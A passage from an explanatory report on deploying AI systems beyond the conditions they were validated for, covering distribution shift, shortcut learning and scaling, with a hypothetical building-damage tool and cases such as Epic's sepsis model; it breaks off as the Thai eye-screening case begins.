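# Using AI systems outside the conditions they were validated for

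## What it means to validate an AI system for a particular use

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it performs well enough for a stated use under stated conditions. This mostly involves running the system on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes, and sometimes watching the intended users work with it. Organisations rely on this evidence when they decide to put the system into service. They may keep relying on it after the system moves to a hospital, kind of image or group of users that the validation did not cover.

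Official definitions tie validation to a particular use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, uses the definition in the international standard ISO 9000, where validation is confirmation that the "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". It also defines reliability as performance without failure for a given time "under given conditions". *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in its definition of a system's intended purpose.

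Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" in a different sense, in which "validation data" are examples for tuning a model before its final test. The AI Act uses the phrase this way, and so does a testing manual from the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since 2025). DoD (2024) specifies that validation data come from the same population as the training data, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere. FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, from the US regulator of medical products, avoids the engineers' usage because "validation" already has a regulatory meaning there. Even in the ordinary sense, the word can mislead. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for use, when many models that have undergone some form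 of validation still perform poorly.

### A tool that finds damaged buildings

A hypothetical emergency management agency uses a tool that marks each building in aerial photographs of storm-hit towns as damaged or intact. A trained analyst checks every building marked as damaged before the agency sends inspectors. The agency validated the tool on daytime photographs of storm damage in one region's coastal towns, where it found 90 of every 100 damaged buildings and wrongly marked 5 of every 100 intact ones as damaged. Three proposals followed: to use the tool after wildfires, to run it on photographs from night flights, and to lend it to agencies in other countries.

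The test supports the claim that this version of the tool, given daytime photographs from this camera, finds about 90% of storm-damaged buildings in this region's coastal towns, and that this rate is good enough for trained analysts who check every flag. It does not support the broader claim that the tool finds 90% of damaged buildings. The supported claim concerns a particular combination of system, task, population, users and operating environment. The population is whatever the system judges, such as patients or buildings. The operating environment is the physical, organisational and human surroundings in which people actually use the system.

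The short sentence can't stand in for the long one because the same test results can fit more than one description of what the tool does. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. This fits the rule that all emeralds are green, but it also fits the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise, so the emeralds examined so far can't show which rule is right. Similarly, the tool's 90% score fits both "recognises damaged buildings" and "recognises torn roofs in sunlight". More photographs of the same coast might never show which description is correct, but photographs of a burned suburb could do so quickly.

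### Why the evidence belongs to the whole arrangement

Reynolds builds on the argument-based account of validity, which the measurement scholar Michael Kane developed in educational testing. On this account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the account to machine learning and requires researchers to state the inference they want to draw from a benchmark before they assess the support for it.

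Most real decisions need several inferences in a row, and here Reynolds adds a complication. Write $C_1$ and $C_2$ for two steps of an argument, $C_2 \circ C_1$ for the argument that takes one after the other, and $\mathrm{Warr}$ for "has enough support for the declared use". Then

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

Each step in a chain of evidence can be well supported even if the chain as a whole is not. Suppose one study measures the damage tool's errors on coastal photographs, and another shows that analysts catch most errors in damage maps. If the analysts in the second study used a different tool with obvious errors, the agency still doesn't know how well its own analysts will correct its own tool. Reynolds requires that the steps match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or that separate evidence justify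 combining them despite the difference. In his real example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A model's score can depend heavily on where it was tested. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts hip fractures from X-ray images. Its c-statistic, the chance that it scores a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one, was 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. The figure fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Most of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from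 who the patients were and how the hospital handled them, so a hospital with different scanners and procedures would have had little reason to expect 0.78.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can ever call a prediction model validated without qualification. Even external validation, which means testing on data from a place or population that played no part in development, shows only how the model performs in one setting at one time. They add that good results from tens of varied locations, with little difference between them, would be "important and reassuring", though still no guarantee for the next location. Evidence that broad can therefore support a general claim about a model.

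### Validated scope and expanded use

The validated scope of a system is the set of tasks, populations, users, surroundings and system versions that its validation evidence covers. Expanded use is any use outside that scope. It can result from a formal decision or develop gradually as people find new uses for a system they like. The table gives one example of each kind of expansion for the damage tool.

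| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place or conditions | An agency abroad runs the tool on its own coast, or the aircraft starts to fly at night. |
| Population | The tool judges burned houses instead of storm-damaged ones. |
| Task | An insurer uses the flags to estimate repair costs. |
| Users | Volunteers take over from trained analysts. |
| Human review | Inspectors set out before an analyst has checked the flags. |
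| Scale | The agency goes from one town per storm to the whole region overnight. |
| Version | The developer retrains the model on new photographs. |
| Connected equipment | A drone camera replaces the aircraft's camera. |

A single proposal often involves several of these. Lending the tool abroad changes the place, the buildings and the users at once.

Changes in how people review the tool's output, or in the scale of its use, are easier to miss than a new place or task because the tool's stated purpose stays the same. For example, if the tool wrongly flags 5 of every 100 intact buildings, a town with 2,000 intact buildings produces 100 false alarms, which an analyst can clear. A region with 400,000 intact buildings produces 20,000. The error rate is the same, but the careful checking that made it acceptable may no longer be possible.

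Van Calster and colleagues note that "better" measurements, taken under stricter protocols than those used for the development data, can make a prediction model perform worse. Even an upgrade that sounds harmless, such as a sharper camera for the damage tool, would therefore need testing like any other change.

A system may still work outside its validated scope, but the existing evidence doesn't settle whether it will. Research on building damage shows why an agency should hesitate to guess. *BRIGHT* (2025), a dataset of disasters around the world, includes results for models that detect damage from radar images. The models are scored by the overlap between the area they mark as damaged and the truly damaged area, as a share of the two areas combined. For damaged buildings, the overlap was about 60% in hurricanes, about 50% in floods and below 20% in wildfires. Radar differs from ordinary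 photography, so these figures don't predict the hypothetical tool's score on wildfires, but they are a reason not to treat damage from different kinds of disaster as a single category.

There is also encouraging evidence. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) applied a system called SIREN to Hurricane Ian and to the 2025 Eaton and Palisades fires without any event-specific training, and reports that it can support rapid assessment of new disasters. This kind of transfer is possible, but finding out whether a given tool can do it requires testing the tool on disasters it hasn't seen. Much of the field hasn't done this testing. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a large part of the literature still studies a single disaster in a single region.

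A successful trial can cover fewer conditions than it appears to. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes a drone exercise in which a damage model did well on six missions in Florida. The model's training data included a lot of Florida hurricane imagery, so this result was expected. The exercise also involved no actual disaster, so most buildings were intact and the model's ability to grade real damage went largely untested. One of the model's errors involved lighting, which may be a concern for night flights.

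### Drift, misuse and a case that fits neither neatly

Statisticians call any mismatch between test data and live data distribution shift. Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time while the intended use stays the same. If the coastal towns gradually replace their shingle roofs with metal ones, the damage tool will increasingly be used on roofs its validation didn't cover, even though no one has proposed a new use.

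Van Calster and colleagues report that EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the problem. A model can also cause its own drift, because if doctors act on its warnings and save the patients it flagged, the outcomes no longer match the predictions.

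The FDA defines "data drift" as change over time, but its examples also include differences between medical practices and in the context of use. A clinic that installs a tool from elsewhere may therefore see a problem described as "drift" when the cause is the change of location.

Misuse is use that breaks rules set by the system's provider or the user's own organisation. If the agency forbids using the damage tool to look for unlicensed building work, an official who does so anyway is misusing it. The official is also using the tool outside its validated scope, so the same act can be both misuse and expanded use. But many expanded uses break no rule, because nobody thought to write a rule against them.

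A hypothetical in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* shows how easily misuse and a new use can be confused. Suppose Microsoft's terms forbid customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, and someone at a customer company starts screening CVs with it. Microsoft would consider this misuse, but the company may see it as a sensible new task for software it already pays for, and if a manager approves, it becomes company practice. The distinction matters legally because, under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act's category for uses with strict requirements, takes on the duties of a provider, possibly without realising it.

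The Act doesn't fully settle whose view of the purpose counts. Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, which leaves no clear place for the company's own written policy, even though its staff are more likely to have read it. In its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), White & Case criticizes the definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for relying on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines it. That criticism is a little overstated, since Article 3 names the provider.

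Whether a new use is labelled drift, misuse or planned expansion matters less for validation than for the remedy. Whoever is at fault, an organisation can learn very little about how the assistant ranks job candidates from evidence on how it drafts emails. The remedies differ because an organisation can catch drift only by monitoring the system in use, can stop misuse by enforcing its rules, and can test the system before a planned expansion.

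### The US audit office and the military's testers

Two US institutions have had to deal with these questions on a large scale. One is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. It examines how federal agencies spend public money and run their programmes (GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026), and it recommends changes that agencies may accept or reject. Its first work in this field was *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework for agencies and others that use AI.

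DoD has long divided testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing gives feedback on a system's design before initial production or deployment, and both contractors and the government carry it out, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Only the government carries out operational testing, which assesses whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. *Title 10*, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, defines operational testing more specifically as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is fit for use "by typical military users".

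For the damage tool, a developmental test might have engineers run it on labelled photographs and compare the error rates with the specification. A tool that passes this test can still fail an operational test, in which the analysts who will be on duty would use it during a realistic storm response, with photographs arriving late and phone calls interrupting their work.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. The statute bars the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice, so that the person who judges a finished system did not help develop it. This division suits aircraft better than software that keeps changing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force,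 found that testing in two separate, sequential phases fails for AI because models need retraining and retesting as operational conditions change.

The Director's office has fewer staff for this work after the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts in May 2025. GAO found in June 2026 that the office had less capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

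## Why good test results do not carry over to new conditions

A test score is an average over the cases the testers happened to use. The damage tool's error rates come from storm photographs of one coast. A different mix of buildings, or a change in what people do with the flags, can make those rates misleading even if the tool stays the same.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write $x$ for the input to a system, such as a photograph of a building, and $y$ for the correct answer, such as "damaged" or "intact". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, uses the standard breakdown of how often each combination of $x$ and $y$ occurs:

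$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

$P(x)$ describes how common each kind of photograph is, and $P(y)$ describes how common damage is. $P(y \mid x)$ is the chance of damage given the photograph, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what damaged and intact buildings look like. Each kind of shift changes one of these distributions and leaves another unchanged.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the damage tool |
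|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | More of the photographs show buildings in shadow. |
| Prevalence shift (also "label shift" or "prior probability shift") | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | A weak storm damages 2% of buildings, not 20%. |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | After an earthquake, an intact-looking roof more often hides a damaged building. |

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and prevalence shift subtle. When damage becomes rarer, photographs of torn roofs become rarer too, so $P(x)$ changes. A dark patch on a roof is now more likely to be a shadow than a hole, so $P(y \mid x)$ also changes. This is a prevalence shift because damaged buildings still look the same as before.

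A move to new conditions usually involves several shifts at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system trained on daytime images and then used at night, which is a covariate shift. If the damage tool's first night flight also followed a weak storm, the agency would face a prevalence shift as well.

### Rarer damage makes flags less reliable

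Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $s$ the sensitivity (the share of damaged buildings that the tool finds) and $t$ the specificity (the share of intact buildings that it leaves unflagged). The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi)}.$$

The tool flags 90% of damaged buildings ($s = 0.90$) and leaves 95% of intact ones unflagged ($t = 0.95$). In a town of 1,000 buildings where 20% are damaged, it flags 180 of the 200 damaged buildings and 40 of the 800 intact ones, so about 82% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are damaged, it flags 18 of the 20 damaged buildings and 49 of the 980 intact ones, so about 27% of its flags are correct. Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94% to 95%, so an agency that tracked only accuracy would not notice that most flags were now wrong.

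Prevalence moves for ordinary reasons. For health care, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and evolving clinical practice. It also describes methods that estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled data and the old error rates. If $q$ is the share of buildings that the tool flags in the new town, then

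$$\pi = \frac{q - (1-t)}{s + t - 1}.$$

With 67 flags among 1,000 buildings, this gives the correct figure of $(0.067 - 0.05)/0.85$, or 2%. But the method depends on the old error rates still holding. If unfamiliar roofs doubled the false alarm rate to 10%, the tool would flag 116 buildings and the agency would estimate that nearly 8% were damaged, about four times the true figure.

### A weak group hidden inside a good average

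A covariate shift can lower accuracy by making a difficult group more common. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the cases and the system is right on a share $a_g$ of them, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_g w_g\,a_g.$$

Suppose the damage tool is correct on 96% of buildings in the same condition as their neighbours and 60% of buildings that stand out. If 95% of buildings match their neighbours, overall accuracy is $0.95 \times 96 + 0.05 \times 60$, or about 94%. In a town where 40% stand out, overall accuracy falls to about 82%, even though the tool is just as accurate on each kind of building.

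These invented figures are close to some real ones. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine damage-assessment models on xBD, the main public collection of satellite images for this task. The models gave the right damage level for 94% to 96% of buildings whose neighbours mostly had the same level. But they missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Such isolated buildings made up 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD (excluding floods), but 43% of those in İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes.

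The usual xBD test could not have revealed this difference. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that the training and test sets are random splits of the same ten disasters, so any group that is rare in one is also rare in the other.

The prevalence calculation assumed that sensitivity stays at 90%, but it may fall after a weak storm, which probably leaves more of its damaged buildings isolated among intact ones. If the tool found only 60% of them, roughly as the real models did, a town with 2% damage would yield 12 correct flags and 49 false ones per 1,000 buildings, so only about 20% of flags would be correct.

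### Re-weighting old results

If the agency knows how the new town differs from the old one, it may be able to correct its test results without new testing. Importance weighting counts each old test case more or less heavily, depending on how common such cases are in the new setting. With $L$ as the error on a case (1 if the tool is wrong and 0 if it is right), the expected error in the new setting is

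$$E_{\text{new}}[L] = E_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,L\right].$$

A test of 1,000 buildings might include 950 that match their neighbours and 50 that stand out, with the tool making 38 errors on the first group and 20 on the second. In the new town, 60% of buildings match and 40% stand out, so each test building that stands out gets a weight of $0.40/0.05 = 8$ and each of the others a weight of about 0.63. The re-weighted total is about 184 errors per 1,000 buildings, which matches the 82% accuracy above. Of those 184 errors, 160 come from just 20 observed errors, so the estimate is much less certain than a test of 1,000 buildings would suggest.

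The method fails if the new setting contains inputs that the old test never covered. The old test had no night photographs, so calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no old results to apply the weight to. Without further assumptions, the agency can only set bounds on the tool's accuracy. If 40% of the new photographs come from night flights and the tool stays 94% accurate by day, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 96%.

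In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) state that this kind of correction requires sufficient overlap between the old and new inputs, and the same $P(y \mid x)$ in both settings. The evaluator can't check the second condition directly without outcomes from the new setting. When the researchers deliberately violated it in simulations, every method they compared became increasingly biased.

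They also deal with a problem the damage agency would face: organisations often learn the true answer only for cases that someone chose to check. Using intensive care records, they trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, correcting for differences between the patients and for missing laboratory results. For a marker of heart trouble, the first hospital's uncorrected error rate was well below the corrected estimates at two of the others. Nobody knew the true error rates there, but the researchers' method was the least biased in a simulation with known outcomes.

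The correction requires that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. The damage agency sends inspectors only to flagged buildings, so it can't tell from its inspection records how many damaged buildings the tool missed. To use the correction, it would have to inspect some unflagged buildings too.

Extrapolating from tested conditions to untested ones is harder for machine learning systems than for a bridge or an aircraft wing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that this is because small changes in the input can change the output chaotically, and no underlying theory predicts how.

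### When the same photograph means something different

Concept shift defeats re-weighting even if the new photographs look just like the old ones. In the town where 20% of buildings were damaged, the tool left 780 buildings unflagged, and 20 of these were in fact damaged. Now imagine an earthquake that produces the same 1,000 photographs, but in which one in ten of the unflagged buildings has cracked walls or a collapsed lower floor under an intact roof. The tool has still found 180 damaged buildings, but it has missed 78. Its sensitivity is

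$$\frac{180}{180 + 78} \approx 70\%.$$

Since $P(x)$ hasn't changed, every importance weight is 1 and the correction leaves the old figure of 90% unchanged. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* notes that a collapsed or cracked building can look undamaged from above because its roof appears intact. Recognizing roofs better would not supply the information missing from the photograph.

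The correct answer can also change because people define it differently. On xBD's damage scale, water around a building counts as minor damage even if the building looks untouched. Some mapping services have a separate level for "possibly damaged" buildings, while some researchers count those buildings as intact. If an agency that counted them as damaged began using the damage tool, the tool's measured error rate would change even on the same photographs.

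### Reliance on incidental features

A system can score well by using something that merely accompanies the correct answer. Consider a useless damage tool that ignores the building and reports the condition of its neighbours. If $n$ is the neighbours' condition, the tool's accuracy is

$$A = P(y = n).$$

This tool's accuracy equals the percentage of buildings that match their neighbours, so it is 95% accurate where 95% match and 60% accurate where 60% match. In the first town, it is slightly more accurate than the real tool, which is 94% accurate.

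Guo and colleagues tested whether real models rely on a building's neighbours by cutting buildings out of their photographs and pasting them, pixels unchanged, into different surroundings. They tested seven of their nine models and excluded floods, because the surroundings are part of the definition of flood damage. The models marked as damaged 73% to 87% of intact buildings pasted into heavily damaged areas, but only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings pasted into intact areas. When the researchers erased a building from damaged surroundings, the models marked 56% to 89% of the empty spots as damaged.

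Neighbouring buildings were only part of the explanation. A model given only the building and a thin rim around it was almost unaffected by the moves but still missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues suggest that such buildings are rare in the training data and may look different from the debris of a flattened street.

In medicine, the incidental feature a model learns is often which hospital an image came from. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and scanners also leave distinct traces in images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that general-purpose models of tissue images grouped the images more by medical centre than by biology. When the models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse images from the same centre. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses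 in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. That shortcut would have improved the model's score on a test using samples from the same hospitals.

### What people do with the output

The agency's results also depend on the analysts who check the flags. If $N$ is the number of buildings and $c$ is the share of false flags that the analysts catch, the number of intact buildings that inspectors visit for nothing is

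$$F = N(1-\pi)(1-t)(1-c).$$

In the town with 40 false flags, inspectors make 4 wasted visits if trained analysts catch 90% of them, 20 if volunteers catch half, and 40 if they set out before anyone has checked the flags. The tool's accuracy is 94% in all three cases, so repeating the original test on the tool alone would not reveal the tenfold difference in wasted visits.

The value of $c$ can also change even when the analysts stay the same. An analyst who easily notices that the tool has mistaken a blue tarpaulin for a hole might, like the tool, be fooled by a shadow at night.

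### More errors at larger scale

With a constant error rate $e$, the expected number of errors is $N \times e$. The harm can grow faster than the number of errors if the number of analysts stays the same. Suppose the agency runs the tool on a hundred towns like this one in a single night, and its ten analysts can check 300 flags each. The tool produces 22,000 flags, 4,000 of them false, and the analysts check 3,000. If inspectors act on the rest unchecked, they make about 3,500 wasted visits. They would have made 400 if the agency had handled the towns one by one and reviewed every flag.

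Using a tool at a larger scale also exposes rare faults that testing is likely to miss. A fault that affects one building in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 buildings, but a run over 400,000 buildings would produce about 40 cases. These errors are likely to resemble one another, because one tool would tend to overlook the same kind of building everywhere, whereas separate teams of human assessors in a hundred towns would make different mistakes.

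### Whether larger models and more varied data solve the problem

One could argue that much of this describes small models with narrow training data, and that little would be new to a model trained on enough photographs from enough places. Some good evidence supports this view. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether a model groups tissue images by their biology or by the hospital they came from. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on that test for seven models, where higher scores mean less influence from the hospital.

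| Model | Slides in training data | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.630 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.757 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.892 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1,000,000 | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 0.861 |

Except for HERO, the models trained on more data scored higher. Across a wider set of 20 models, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the size of the training data, though none of the 20 was fully robust. In the smaller comparison, HERO scored highest despite being trained on less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2. The company that developed HERO had balanced its training images across tissue types, but acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of this balancing from other differences between the models.

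*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies a simplified language model that learns from examples in its prompt, and proves that the largest change of task the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating a change twice as large takes four times the capacity. Experiments on 21 real models showed a broadly similar trend, with diminishing returns in very deep ones. For data in tables, *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that recent models kept improving with more data, even under difficult shifts.

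A model can outperform others in new conditions and still fall just as far below its own test score. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared nine models on three real datasets. Models trained on real-world data scored higher in new conditions than models trained on synthetic data, but their scores dropped by about the same amount. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), larger or pre-trained models often reduced errors more in familiar conditions than in new ones, which widened the relative gap between the two.

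Much of the disagreement is about which of these two results matters. Suppose a new damage-assessment tool raises accuracy from 94% to 97% on the home coast and from 80% to 83% after wildfires. It is the better tool to buy for either use. But an agency that skipped the wildfire test because of the 97% result would overestimate the tool's accuracy after wildfires by 14 points, as it would have with the old tool.

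Larger models don't always perform better in new conditions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that enlarging ordinary image classifiers brought no gain on a shifted tissue dataset and only one early gain on a satellite dataset. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. When the researchers laid text over the images, the smallest version changed 25% of its answers and the larger ones changed 39% to 49%. Added text is a much narrower change than a move to a new hospital or country, so this result shows only that a larger model isn't always more stable.

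Even the newest general-purpose models need to be tested on the task at hand, because broad training is no substitute. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, which introduced SIREN, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on counting damaged buildings in pairs of satellite images. Their counts were off by an average of 4.7 and 6.0 buildings per pair, respectively, compared with 2.9 for SIREN and 3.1 to 3.8 for four specialised models. The comparison favours the specialists, which had trained on images from the same collection, and the study's test on new disasters did not include the general-purpose models.

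Variety in the training data matters, but it does not help when the source of an image reveals its label. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tissue images, draws on more than 140 institutions. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model can therefore identify the cancer type by recognising the site, and adding more sites of this kind would only teach it more shortcuts.

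That paper's remedy is to train on matched images of the same tissue from several scanners and with several stains, so that the model can no longer infer the answer from the scanner. Guo and colleagues similarly swapped the surroundings of buildings during training and added a component that processes only the building. Together, these changes cut the share of intact buildings marked as damaged from 73–87% to 27–44% when the buildings were moved into a damaged area. Both remedies addressed a shortcut that researchers had already identified, so they offer less protection against unnoticed ones.

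It is also hard to predict which model will perform best under new conditions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* describes a contest to detect illegal waste dumps in which every entry performed acceptably on the test data, but none beat a no-skill method on the contest's main score when run on the organisers' separate challenge data. According to the review, there is no known reliable way to predict how methods will rank on a new dataset.

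Prevalence would affect the reliability of even a far better model's flags. If a tool for detecting building damage had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 96% of its flags would be correct where 20% of buildings are damaged, but only about two-thirds would be correct where 2% are damaged.

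## What happened when systems were moved to new settings

Few public cases record how an AI system performed both before and after it was moved to a new setting. Most of the good ones come from hospitals, whose records show which patients later turned out to be ill. Evidence from public roads consists mainly of incident reports, and public evidence from the military consists almost entirely of one general's remarks.

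### A sepsis warning in US hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to look for the first signs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a c-statistic between 0.76 and 0.83, where random guessing would score 0.5.

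In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model at the University of Michigan's health system. They compared its scores during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with the patients' later outcomes, and found a c-statistic of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about 12% of these involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors already knew.

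The University of Michigan's test differed from Epic's in method as well as in hospital. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the original model used antibiotics as an input. Some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore have come from doctors who already suspected it.

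Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The drop to 0.63 reflects both a change of hospital and a change of definition, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Either way, a hospital that expected Epic's figure on its own wards could have seen much worse performance.

There is clearer evidence that the model's performance depends on the hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of the same model at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are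 already very ill. If so, the model was least accurate at the hospitals that most needed its warnings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the c-statistic ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published tests of the first version.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model, meaning each hospital system fits it to its own past patients. The model's developers also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection and organ failure.

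Wong and colleagues tested this version at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, using the scores it produced in live use. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert cutoff so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
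| C-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerted patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version, which ran silently in the background, had c-statistics from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites, which was a reasonable guide to the average hospital in the study but gave little idea of how much performance varied between hospitals.

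The cutoffs differ more than the c-statistics. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and possibly far fewer. MetroHealth had the best c-statistic of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A cutoff that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan therefore catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood, and a vendor's test at another hospital would not reveal this difference.

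Measuring the model's performance per patient also does not show how many alerts staff receive. When Wong and colleagues counted every 15-minute score separately, they found that staff would have had to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

The study has some weaknesses. Alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the Sepsis-3 definition, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, so this effect was probably small. All four sites had tuned the model before using it, so the results don't show how an untuned copy would perform. The researchers also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

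Many health care organisations kept using the first version after the better second version was released. According to figures Epic gave the researchers, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody treats it in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and roughly 200 retina specialists. In the usual system, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which can take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a model that could read one of these pictures in less than ten minutes.

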